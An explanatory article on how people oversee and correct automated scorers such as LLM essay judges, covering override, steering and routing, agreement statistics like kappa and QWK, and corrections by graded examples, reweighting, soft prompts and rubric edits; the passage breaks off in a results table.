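# Human Oversight of Automated Scoring: How People Correct AI Judgments and Where Their Control Fails

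## Automated scorers and the ways a person can control them

An automated scorer is any system that assigns a grade, rating, rank or risk number to a case. The most familiar example is a credit score, which estimates how likely a borrower is to default. Some courts consult scores that estimate whether a defendant released on bail will miss a hearing or face a new arrest, and some employers use scores to rank job applicants. The newest scorers are LLM judges, which are large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) instructed to evaluate a text against stated criteria. Researchers use them to grade the output of other models, and university staff have begun to try them on student essays. Organisations that use a scorer usually also expect a person to correct its errors and answer for the result, but how well this works depends on what that person can change.

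### What goes in and what comes out

A teacher might use an LLM judge to score 300 history essays against a rubric, which lists the criteria and describes each score level. For each essay, the judge receives an instruction, the rubric and the essay. It returns a score from 1 to 5 for a criterion such as use of evidence, and perhaps a paragraph of reasons.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form of an AI judge, which evaluates one item, a pair or a whole list against criteria and may also use a reference such as a model answer. The judge returns a result, sometimes with an explanation or suggestions for improving the text. The output can also be much shorter. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) capped it at ten tokens (word fragments) so that the judge would return a single digit from 0 to 3. A teacher who gets only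 a digit can check it only against the essay. A paragraph of reasons gives her more to examine and dispute, though it may not describe how the model arrived at the score.

A statistical risk score, by contrast, is computed from a fixed list of variables, such as income and missed payments, using a formula that its makers fitted to past outcomes. The lender later learns which borrowers defaulted. No later event shows what grade a history essay deserved, so its grade can only be compared with those other people would have given it.

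### Steering, override and routing

Suppose the judge gives a 4 for evidence to an essay that strings together long quotations and never analyses them, and the teacher thinks it deserves a 2. She can type a 2 into the grade book, which is called an override. An override replaces one score but leaves the judge unchanged, so the next essay full of quotations will probably get a 4 as well. She can also change how the judge scores, which is called steering, by adding this essay to its instructions as a graded example, rewriting the rubric's line on evidence, or explaining in words what went wrong. Separately, she can decide which essays to read herself and which to leave to the judge. This is called routing, and it doesn't change any scores or rules.

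The phrase "human in the loop" covers all of these kinds of control, so it is a poor description of a person's powers. A column in Communications of the ACM on judging search results sets out four levels of collaboration between people and LLMs. Its "human in the loop" level includes both a person who accepts or rejects each automated judgment and a person who steps in only when models disagree or report low confidence. The first person sees every judgment and can override any of them, while the second sees only a fraction of the cases, chosen by someone else.

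Real systems often combine the three acts. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) describes a system in which an automated engine scores every written answer in the state's school reading and language tests. Human graders then score a random tenth of the responses, those the engine flags as unusual, and those for which the engine's confidence falls below the tenth percentile. The graders do not see the engine's score, so they cannot tell when they disagree with it, but their score becomes final, which amounts to an override. They also steer the engine, because during the test period the contractor retrains it on human scores from the random sample and then rescores all responses. About 28 percent of the 9.7 million responses that spring ended up with a human score.

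Each kind of control has a weakness. Overrides depend on the reviewer's judgment, and automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output too readily, makes reviewers less likely to correct a wrong score. Steering requires the teacher to know what she wants, but her criteria may shift as she grades (criteria drift). Routing can miss wrong scores assigned with high confidence, because they aren't flagged and reach a person only if they are selected at random.

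### Mixed-initiative interaction

In the methods described so far, the person acts on the scorer. An older line of research treats the two as taking turns. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) defines such interfaces as "interfaces that enable users and intelligent agents to collaborate efficiently". Both the person and the system can propose, question and revise steps of the work. For example, an automated essay scorer might ask the teacher whether to deduct a point for a missing citation, and she might respond by editing the rubric and requesting a regrade.

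Horvitz's own example was LookOut, a program that read incoming email and helped the user schedule meetings. From the text of a message it estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead and drafted the appointment, whichever had the highest expected value. For the simple choice between acting and doing nothing, setting the two expected values equal gives a threshold:

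p* = c / (c + b)

Here *c* is how much worse an unwanted action is than doing nothing, and *b* is how much better a wanted action is than doing nothing. The system acts when *p* exceeds p*. If the system can also ask a question, there are two thresholds, and asking is best when *p* falls between them. Users could set these thresholds and could start or dismiss the service at any time.

The same arithmetic applies to routing. If reading an essay whose score was right takes the teacher 1 unit of effort, and catching a wrong score is worth 4 units to her, then the system should send her every essay with a chance of error above 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. In exam week the effort may count as 4 units, which raises the threshold to 0.5. This rule needs a usable estimate of the chance of error. The Texas Education Agency found that its engine performed badly on the responses it had marked as low-confidence,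 so the flag identified hard cases. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, asked three current LLMs to state their confidence alongside each mark and dropped the figures from the analysis as uninformative. A routing rule based on those figures would have sent the teacher more or less arbitrary essays.

### Three tests of a correction

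Whoever corrects a scorer wants more than one repaired grade. Three tests cover most of what one can ask for:

1. The correction fixes the case that prompted it. The essay full of quotations now gets a 2.
2. It carries over to similar cases. Other essays that quote without analysing lose marks too.
3. It leaves unrelated cases unharmed. An essay that quotes at length and analyses every passage keeps its 5.

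An override always passes the first and third tests and always fails the second. Steering can fail any of them, including the first, since a model may give the same 4 after its instructions have changed. Checking the second and third requires held-out cases, which are graded essays that were not used in the steering. It also requires checking each kind of essay separately, because a rewritten rubric that corrects twenty grades and spoils twenty others leaves the overall rate of agreement with the teacher unchanged.

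The second and third tests are in tension, and there is evidence that a good result on one does little to predict the result on the other. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied seven LLM judges that decided whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits altered only the wording of a claim, while others changed its substance, for instance from a method that may help in one river basin to a method that helps in all of them. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. Chen and colleagues set every judge to keep its verdict on at least 90 percent of the harmless edits. At that setting, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5 percent of harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9 percent of the edits that called for a change. The study edited the texts rather than the judges, so it did not test corrections. But testing a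 correction only for side effects has the same weakness, because a scorer that ignored the correction altogether would pass.

### Measuring human agreement

Human agreement means how closely a scorer's results match those of human graders. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases in which the two give the same result. Suppose the teacher and the judge each mark 100 essays pass or fail:

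| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher passes | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Teacher fails | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 85 essays, so agreement is 0.85. That sounds good until one notices that a judge which passed every essay unread would also score 0.85. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of how far LLM judges match human annotators, gives the standard formula:

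κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each category. Here the teacher passes 85 percent of the essays and the judge passes 90 percent. By chance, they would both pass an essay with probability 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765 and both fail it with probability 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, so Pₑ = 0.78. Kappa is then 0.07/0.22, or about 0.32. The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of zero. Of the 15 essays that the teacher failed, the judge in the table also failed 5.

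The judge in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* agreed with a human expert on 90 percent of the responses he checked. That is barely more than in the example, yet the judge's kappa was 0.786. These figures imply chance agreement of only about 0.53, because the grades were more evenly spread than in the example. Both agreement percentages are hard to interpret without their base rates.

Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement as equally bad. On a scale of 1 to 5 a grader who gives a 4 instead of a 5 has made a smaller mistake than one who gives a 1. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) therefore weights each disagreement by the square of its distance:

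QWK = 1 − (weighted disagreement observed / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) weights each miss by the square of its distance, so a miss by four levels counts sixteen times as much as a miss by one. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), an LLM judge matched the experts' label exactly on only 66.7 percent of items on a five-level scale but had a QWK of 0.84, because most of its misses were close to the experts' label.

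QWK is the usual statistic in essay scoring, and testing programmes commonly ask for at least 0.70. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) traces this rule to the idea that, at a correlation of 0.70, the scoring model explains about half the variance in scores and the other half is error. LLM judges do not always reach 0.70. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 65 studies up to August 2025, most of them on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, and reports QWK values from 0.00 to 0.97. Newer models also fell short when Corsi and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities without graded examples. The best QWK was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham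 and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan.

QWK can also rise while the grades get worse. All three models' marks were bunched in the middle of the scale, so two assignments that human graders marked 10 points apart were only 2.5 to 3 points apart in the models' marks. Stretching Claude's marks to match the human spread raised its QWK from 0.393 to 0.491, but also raised the average error from 7.39 to 7.58 points. Adding 3.9 points to every mark instead raised QWK less, to 0.459, but cut the average error to 6.71 points. A student would presumably prefer the second correction. For related reasons, *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) counts a model as well aligned with graders only if its QWK is high and its average bias is close to zero.

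Kendall's tau measures only whether the judge and the teacher put essays in the same order. It is the number of pairs of essays they rank the same way, minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. Four essays make six pairs, so if the judge reverses one of them, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A judge that marks every essay a full level too low still has a tau of 1. This error wouldn't change which essay wins a prize, but it could fail students who should pass.

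Krippendorff's alpha handles more than two graders and gaps in the data:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Users of alpha choose how to count the distance between two grades, so the same formula works for categories, ranks and numbers. Alpha measures agreement within any group of graders, even one that includes no people. Corsi and colleagues report an alpha of 0.77 among their three models. A second model is a weak check on the first because the models' errors were correlated. The models agreed with each other most closely at Manchester Metropolitan, where they matched the human markers least, and all three erred in the same direction on 63.4 percent of assignments, compared with the 18.8 percent expected if their errors had been independent.

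### Why agreement is not validity

All of these statistics take human grades as the standard, but human graders also disagree with one another. *Judge's Verdict* therefore checks whether a judge's kappa falls within the normal range for human annotators, who averaged 0.801. This test is sensible where people agree, but where they don't, automated scores are at best descriptive aids, as *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) concludes for some kinds of physics marking.

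A high QWK does not even guarantee that automated scores predict graders' collective judgment well. Casabianca and colleagues describe a test item with a QWK of 0.86, well above the usual threshold. When they compared the automated scores with each response's "true score", the average it would get from many human raters, the squared error was only 25 percent lower than if every response had been given the same average mark.

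A further question is whether the score is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, treats its judge's kappa of 0.746 against the majority of human raters as strong evidence of validity, because it takes this agreement to show that the judge detects the same quality that trained practitioners do. This reasoning has some merit, since a judge that contradicted practitioners would be hard to defend. But Chehbouni and colleagues point out that correlation with human ratings is only one of seven kinds of evidence for validity, called convergent validity, and that it presupposes that the human ratings are themselves valid.

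Two graders can also reach the same mark for different reasons. In the study by Corsi and colleagues, the university and measurable features of the writing, such as length, vocabulary and sentence structure, together explained 38.5 percent of the variance in the models' combined marks, but only 11.1 percent in the human marks. Part of that gap arises because averaging several models removes noise, but the same factors still explained at least 32 percent of the variance for each model alone. Complex sentences raised the machine marks and had no detectable effect on the human ones. A judge that rewards complex sentences will agree with the teacher as long as the students who write them also tend to write good essays, but it will stop agreeing once students learn what it rewards. Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in the data that researchers use to validate judges. Across five public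 sets of paired answers, a simple predictor based only on surface form reproduced 55 to 67 percent of the labels, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The rubric can also be at fault. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers scored 30 Korean essays with one 100-point rubric, and the essays by language models scored higher on average for formal features and organisation. The students' essays had the highest or joint highest averages for creativity and natural phrasing, the criteria on which the readers agreed least. An automated judge adjusted to match those readers' totals perfectly would reproduce the rubric's priorities, and no agreement statistic would show whether those priorities were right.

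## Correcting a scorer with graded examples

A teacher who overrides a score creates a graded example, which pairs an essay with the grade she thinks it deserves. There are four common ways to use it to correct the judge. She can paste the example into the judge's instructions. She can store it with her other corrections and have software look up the closest ones for each new essay. She can leave the judge unchanged and fit a formula that converts its output into scores closer to her grades. Or an engineer can train part or all of the model on her grades. Pasting and lookup can start with a single essay, while fitting and training usually need dozens to thousands of graded essays.

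All four inherit a problem from the example itself: it shows what grade an essay should get without showing why.

### What one example leaves open

The essay full of quotations that the teacher regraded from 4 to 2 might also wander off the question halfway through and run to 400 words in a class that averages 900. Even if she objected only to the quotations, the judge receives only the essay and the 2, which fit at least three rules: mark down weak evidence, mark down digressions, or mark down short essays.

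Call the penalties for these faults *e*, *t* and *l*, and suppose an essay with none of them gets a 4. The corrected essay then requires only that

e + t + l = 2

The teacher means *e* = 2 and the others zero, but *l* = 2 with the others zero fits just as well, and so does any mixture that adds up to 2. Ten more essays with all three faults would only repeat the same equation. Essays with a single fault separate the rules:

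| Essay | Teacher | Evidence rule | Topic rule | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regraded essay, with all three faults | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Long and on topic, quotations not analysed | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Long and off topic, quotations well analysed | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Short and on topic, quotations well analysed | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

All three rules fix the case that prompted the correction. Only the evidence rule also corrects the long essay with the same fault, and each of the others wrongly lowers the score of an essay that deserved its 4. A teacher who rechecks only the essay she corrected can't tell these outcomes apart. If she adds the long essay with unanalysed quotations as a second example, *e* must be 2, and the other penalties must be zero unless the judge adds points for faults. But to pick that essay, she has to guess which rules the judge might confuse.

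The example also doesn't show how large the correction should be. She may want to deduct two points for unanalysed quotations or to cap such essays at 2. An essay that would otherwise earn a 5 would get a 3 under the first rule and a 2 under the second. Or she may be a harsher grader than the judge, in which case most of the judge's 4s are too high.

An LLM judge doesn't solve equations. Its training probably makes some rules more likely than others, and an instruction to score evidence should favour the evidence rule. How well this works in practice has to be tested.

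### Examples in the prompt

Researchers call a prompt with graded examples "few-shot" and one without them "zero-shot". *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (Zhao, Silva and Poulsen, 2025) compared the two on three public sets of short exam answers, using three OpenAI models from 2024. Each few-shot prompt contained general instructions, the question, five graded answers to that question and the new answer to be graded. On answers from a data structures course, GPT-4o's correlation with the instructors' grades was 0.64 without examples and 0.80 with five random ones. Its root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight, fell from 20.6 to 14.9 points out of 100. Random examples helped all three models on all three sets.

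These prompts contained no model answer, so an example with full marks also showed the model what a correct answer looked like. A history essay has no single correct answer, and the evidence for essays is more mixed. In *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, Kubesch, Huber and Havas (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from late 2024, grade 101 school-leaving exams from 1 (best) to 5. Without examples, the QWK for the final grade was 0.29. They then had the model guess each example text's grade before giving it the correct one. Three texts (a perfect one, an average one and a failed one) raised QWK to 0.40, but five texts, one for each grade, lowered it to 0.25.

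The order of the examples also changed the grades. The model graded too harshly when the five texts ran from best to worst, and too generously when Kubesch and colleagues reversed the order. A teacher who adds corrections to a prompt as she makes them could therefore shift the whole class's grades, depending on which essay she corrected last.

In other tests, examples did little or nothing. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compared open models with and without examples as judges of replies to hate speech. For pairs of replies to the same post, the judge that agreed most with people had no examples when judging coherence, aggressiveness and suitability, but had examples when judging relevance. Even these judges agreed only weakly with people, with a highest kappa of 0.245. In *LLM-RUBRIC*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) found no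 significant improvement from few-shot prompting in a pilot with GPT-3.5.

AutoCalibrate, a method from 2023, has a language model draft scoring criteria from human-graded examples, in a form that people can read. Hashemi and colleagues cite it among the techniques that made automated scores agree more closely with people's.

### Looking up similar corrections

A teacher who has made 200 corrections can't usefully paste them all into every prompt, so retrieval picks a few for each new essay. Software converts every corrected essay and the new essay into embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that similar texts lie close together. It then measures the distances and puts the few corrected essays closest to the new one into the prompt, with their grades.

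In the study by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o's correlation rose further, from 0.80 to 0.88, when it was given the five nearest answers instead of five random ones. Retrieving the nearest answers worked better than choosing at random in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception was o1-preview on questions about computer networks, where the correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.78 in a sample of 200 answers.

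Retrieval also gave the best result for the Austrian exams, and adding more examples again did not improve the grading. QWK was 0.48 with the single most similar text, 0.47 with four and 0.38 with seven. Even the best run, with one example, matched the human final grade only 30.8 percent of the time, compared with 20.8 percent without examples. That gain is less certain because the two runs probably covered different exams. The accuracy percentages that Kubesch and colleagues report are consistent with 78 exams for the run with one example and 101 for the run with none.

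Retrieval appeals to the teacher because a correction affects only essays that resemble the one she corrected. But similarity depends on the embedding. Two essays on the Treaty of Versailles may lie close together even if only one analyses its sources, while an essay on Meiji Japan with the fault she corrected may lie far away. The software could then apply the correction to a good essay and miss a bad one. The nearest essays also tend to share several features with the new one, so they do little to distinguish the evidence rule from the length rule. Regrading the corrected essay doesn't test the correction, because the software will retrieve that same essay and its grade.

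### Fitting a correction on top of the scorer

The simplest fitted correction adds a constant, like the 3.9 points that Corsi and colleagues added to each of Claude's marks. But if the judge gave a 4 to both the essay full of quotations and a good essay, a formula that uses only the judge's score can't lower one without also lowering the other. To treat them differently, it needs more information about each text.

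Hashemi and colleagues obtained this information by asking GPT-3.5 nine questions about each conversation between a user and a technical help system. The questions covered matters such as naturalness, citations, conciseness and the user's overall satisfaction. For each question they recorded the probability that the model assigned to every possible answer. A small neural network then used all of these probabilities to predict how a particular person would rate the conversation. Each of its layers multiplies its input by

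W + Wᵃ

where W is a set of weights common to all the human judges and Wᵃ is an adjustment for judge *a*. If one person cares more about brevity than another, the network can predict different ratings from them for the same conversation.

The network was trained on 741 ratings that 24 people gave to 250 simulated conversations, then tested on 223 real conversations. On a satisfaction scale from 1 to 4, GPT-3.5's own rating had an error of 0.901, worse than the 0.82 from always guessing the average. Correcting that rating alone, even separately for each person, only reduced the error to 0.784. Using all nine questions reduced it to 0.422, or to 0.601 without the personal adjustments.

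The size of this improvement is hard to judge. Hashemi and colleagues calculate that the network explains about three quarters of the variance in people's ratings. But its predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with those ratings, which would normally mean that it explains about 12 percent of the variance. Both figures can be right only if they summarise the data in different ways.

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a simpler formula to much newer models. They had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail, and separately pick the better response overall. Among the 19 judges whose answers didn't depend heavily on response order, two judges who picked different winners still agreed on 85.9 percent of the attribute comparisons, so much of their disagreement seems to be about which attributes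 matter.

This suggests that one can correct a judge by changing the weights and keeping its attribute judgments. Cao and colleagues model the probability that response A is better as

P(A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each *d* records which response has more of an attribute, each *w* is the weight of that attribute, *b* is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. For each of 17 datasets, the researchers fitted the weights to the reference labels on three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Average accuracy rose from 66.48 to 71.97 percent, and each of the 21 judges improved on average.

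Much of this gain comes from one dataset, RM-Bench, where accuracy rose from 65.05 to 94.44 percent. Without RM-Bench, the average gain is 3.99 points. In the pairs that Cao and colleagues took from it, the preferred response was plain and the rejected one was more elaborate and formatted. The labels therefore fit both "prefer the better answer" and "prefer the plainer answer". The teacher's regraded essay had the same problem with only one example. Here there were 860 training pairs, and adding more of the same kind would not have solved it.

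For four judges, Cao and colleagues also compared reweighting with LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small matrices added to the model. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the numbers of labels are per dataset:

| Judge | No correction | Reweighting, 32 labels | Reweighting, 256 | Fine-tuning, 256 | Reweighting, all labels | Fine-tuning, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79 | 66.02 | 67.78 | 65.70 | 69.49 | 72.94 |
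| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74 | 67.21 | 70.80 | 66.43 | 71.58 | 73.50 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79 | 69.96 | 72.46 | 70.96 | 74.29 | 75.65 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.91 | 66.67 | 70.16 | 64.81 | 72.04 | 68.48 |

With 32 labels, two judges improved and two got slightly worse. With 256, reweighting improved all four and beat fine-tuning on each, while fine-tuning made two judges worse. With all the labels (a median of 2,131 per dataset), fine-tuning did better than reweighting on three. Cao and colleagues suggest that a label shows which response should win but not which attribute judgments or priorities should change, so a few hundred labels provide little guidance for fine-tuning, which has more to change than reweighting does.

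It also takes more computation than you would expect from the formula. The judge compares each pair on 87 attributes in both orders, which requires 174 model calls. A version with only the six most heavily weighted attributes kept most of the gain, for instance 70.94 percent instead of 71.58 on Qwen3.5-9B. On three of the four judges, it beat a written rubric naming the same six attributes by 1.75 to 2.80 points, and on the fourth the two were nearly equal.

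Reweighting sometimes reduced accuracy substantially. On JudgeBench, which includes many questions with a correct answer, average accuracy fell by 2.35 points. Kimi-K3, the strongest judge there, dropped from 93.5 to 80.5 percent, getting 20 fewer of the 154 pairs right, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, one of the weakest, rose from 50.6 to 66.9 percent. The weights came from JudgeBench's own training labels, so poor transfer from other data doesn't explain the decline. A likelier reason is that the formula uses only the attribute judgments and discards the judge's overall verdict. If a strong model can work out the right answer, its verdict contains information that a weighted sum of attributes loses.

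Reweighting would help the teacher if the judge already rates the essay's evidence as weak but gives that rating too little weight. If the judge rates a string of quotations as strong evidence, new weights can lower the grade only by penalising something else, such as length, which could correct the grade on this essay but make the grades on others less accurate.

### Training the model on graded cases

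Soft prompt tuning changes less of the model than most forms of training. A model converts the words of an ordinary prompt into vectors, and a soft prompt is a set of extra vectors, corresponding to no words, placed in front of them. During training, an algorithm adjusts only these extra vectors to make the model more likely to give the human grade.

Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, tried this on replies from shopping chatbots. Three people had rated each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The training target was the rounded average of their ratings, so the method learned how the annotators rated in practice, which may differ from what their guidelines said. Each soft prompt had 32 vectors. For Llama 3.1 8B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so training adjusted 131,072 numbers, compared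 with about eight billion in the model.

After training on 9,615 replies, the best soft prompt improved agreement on held-out replies for all four models and all three qualities. In one of the largest gains, Krippendorff's alpha for the smallest Qwen model's bias ratings rose from −0.762 to 0.746, where a negative value means worse than chance. But these baselines were easy to beat. The small Qwen model gave nearly everything a very low score, and Llama 3.1 8B had partly reversed the toxicity scale, so flipping its scores raised alpha from −0.539 to 0.391. With the annotators' full guidelines in place of the short rubric, the same model reached 0.644 without any training. The soft prompts beat the full guidelines too, but Janusko and colleagues picked the better of two versions of each soft prompt by its test results, which slightly inflates the soft prompts' scores.

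To check that training was responsible, Janusko and colleagues put 32 random, untrained vectors in front of the prompt. These sometimes improved a very poor baseline, but they did worse than the trained vectors in nearly every condition. The toxicity prompts also worked on ToxiGen, a dataset of isolated statements unrelated to shopping or customers. The best model reached an alpha of 0.619 on that dataset, well above its untrained version but lower than on the chatbot replies.

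The vectors must encode much of the task, because the larger Qwen model scored about as well when Janusko and colleagues removed the written rubric. But the experiments can't show whether the vectors encode a general concept of toxicity or the habits of these particular annotators. A teacher couldn't tell from reading the 131,072 numbers whether the judge had adopted her evidence rule or the length rule. She would have to test the judge on essays like those in the table above.

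Training a whole model on graded essays is the older approach, and it still works well when there are enough of them. *LCES* (2025) compares a zero-shot method with scorers trained this way on ASAP, a public collection of school essays. NPCR, a scorer from 2022, reached an average QWK of 0.792 after training on 90 percent of the essays for a single assignment. It beat the zero-shot method, though by less than it beat earlier zero-shot methods. But each new assignment needs a new set of graded essays. A state testing programme can supply one, but a teacher with 300 essays would have to grade most of them first.

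### Copying the graders' errors

Like the agreement statistics, all of these methods treat the human grade as correct. If graders reward long sentences or mark down a dialect, a scorer that fits their grades will tend to do the same. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that a model that matches human judges may still be unfair, because the judges or the rubric may be unfair. Even when the grades are fair, the scorer's remaining errors may fall mainly on one group of students. The grades can also contain the scorer's errors if the graders saw its score before giving theirs.

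Averaging grades from several people can remove much of their error. If three graders make independent errors with variance *s*², the average of their grades has an error variance of *s*²/3. But averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all three share, and a teacher who works alone has no other grades to average with hers. A formula with few weights also offers some protection, because it can't fit a single slip by a tired grader, but it will still reproduce any mistake that she makes regularly.

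Fitting a scorer to graded examples can expose a bias as well as copy it. Cao and colleagues found that longer responses tended to win in one of their datasets and lose in another. A school that found a large positive weight on length could set it to zero, which nobody can do with a soft prompt. This may not fully remove the bias, because other attributes, such as level of detail, may stand in for length. Modelling each grader separately, as Hashemi and colleagues do, also reveals disagreements that an average would hide. The school can see if one grader is much harsher than the rest, although it still has to decide whose standard to apply to a student.

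The objection is also weaker where the graders' own judgment is the only standard. How engaging an essay is depends largely on what its readers think, so a scorer that copies their judgments is working as it should. But the date of a treaty doesn't depend on readers' opinions, and a grader who misses an incorrect date is wrong. Most essay rubrics include both kinds of criteria.

Held-out cases can't reveal errors the scorer copied from its graders if the same people graded those cases, because the test will contain the same errors. A better check is to have other graders re-mark a sample without seeing the students' names, the original grades or the machine's scores, and then compare the results separately for different groups of students.

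## Correcting a scorer by editing its rules

Editing the scorer's rules lets a teacher state why an essay deserves its grade, instead of leaving the judge to infer the reason from a graded example. If the scorer is an explicit formula, she changes a number, such as a weight or a pass mark, and can calculate the effect on every essay. If it is an LLM judge, she changes the text of the rubric and can learn the effect only by running the judge again, because the model has to interpret the new wording.

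### One correction as a number and as a sentence

Suppose a formula scores the use of evidence. Let *q* be the share of an essay's paragraphs that quote a relevant source, and *a* the share that quote one and also analyse it. The formula is

score = 1 + 3q + a

The essay full of unanalysed quotations has *q* = 1 and *a* = 0, so it gets a 4. The teacher thinks it deserves a 2, and she swaps the weights:

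score = 1 + q + 3a

The edit lowers each essay's score by 2(q − a), where q − a is the share of its paragraphs that quote a source without analysing it. An essay that analyses every quotation keeps its grade, and the teacher can list all 300 changes before she accepts the edit. But a person or model still has to classify each paragraph as analysing its source or not, and any error directly affects the grade.

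With an LLM judge, she would rewrite a line of the rubric. "Uses relevant evidence to support the argument" might become "Explains how each quotation supports the argument; an essay that quotes without explaining scores no higher than 2". The new line leaves open whether a paraphrase counts as an explanation, and whether one unexplained quotation out of ten triggers the cap. An essay that relies on statistics and quotes nobody might also lose marks. She can't calculate these effects from the wording, so she needs to test the new line on held-out essays of each kind.

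The two methods can be combined, with an LLM judge scoring narrow criteria and a formula turning those scores into a grade. Cao and colleagues learned the weights of such a formula from labels, but a teacher can also set them by hand.

### Physicians who edited a risk model

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, describe GAM Changer, a program that lets experts edit a statistical model by reshaping curves on a screen. It works on generalized additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each variable. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, such a model has the form

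log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Each *x* is a fact about the patient, such as age. Each *f* is a curve that converts that fact into a contribution to the risk, and β₀ is a constant. Because the contributions are added together, an expert can change one curve without changing the others. Raising the age curve by 0.3 for some patients multiplies their odds by e^0.3, or about 1.35, and does not change anyone else's prediction.

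One of the models estimated the risk of dying from pneumonia from 46 variables. Its predicted risk dropped steeply after the age of 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger. Very few patients were that old, so the drop might have been due to chance. The physicians feared that the low predictions would deprive old people of care, and the team raised the predicted risk for these patients to the level of slightly younger ones.

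GAM Changer immediately showed how the edit affected the 5,000 patients loaded into the program. It changed the results for 28 of them, disproportionately women. Two correct predictions of survival became wrong predictions of death, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004.

That small loss doesn't show that the edit was a mistake. The same model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, probably because doctors had treated them earlier and more intensively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have withheld the care that had kept asthma patients alive. The team removed the effect of asthma, although this could make the model look worse on past records. The program can calculate how an edit changes the predictions, but past outcomes can't settle the medical question of whether the new predictions lead to better care.

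People can also understand a transparent formula and still disagree about how to edit it. Wang and colleagues gave the program to seven data scientists, with a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan. The model's score rose as a borrower's debt went from 0 to 3 percent of income. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since people with no debt may have little experience of repaying it. Two of those five flattened the curve anyway, one to avoid punishing people for having no debt. A third left the rise in place, and a fourth wanted to ask finance experts first.

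### What an edit to a rubric changes

The teacher can edit more in a rubric than in a formula. Besides rewording a clause, she can add context, for instance that students wrote the essays in 45 minutes, or attach graded examples. She can split an overall judgment (a holistic rubric) into separate criteria (an analytic rubric) and request all the scores at once or each in a separate call to the model. She can also change the scale or how the criterion scores combine into a grade.

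Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested several of these edits on two judges from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They used essays from three ASAP assignments, one asking for an opinion and two about a reading passage. Trained raters had given each essay an overall score, and a companion dataset, ASAP++, supplied human scores for criteria such as organisation and word choice. The other texts were language models' responses to 50 instructions from InfoBench, five for each instruction. Three experts had assessed how well the responses followed the instructions, giving each an overall score from 1 to 5 and answering yes-or-no questions about its parts.

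Only the judges received edited rubrics, while the human scores stayed the same. The fully edited version asked for each criterion in a separate call and added context and three examples, with high, middling and low scores. The table gives Kendall's tau between judge and human scores for a selection of the results:

| Scores compared | GPT-4o, one call | GPT-4o, separate calls | GPT-4o, separate calls with examples and context | Llama, one call | Llama, separate calls | Llama, separate calls with examples and context |
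|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice, opinion essays | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Content, first reading assignment | 0.696 | 0.673 | 0.698 | 0.693 | 0.698 | 0.701 |
| Content, second reading assignment | 0.652 | 0.610 | 0.676 | 0.648 | 0.680 | 0.694 |
| Yes-or-no questions, InfoBench | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

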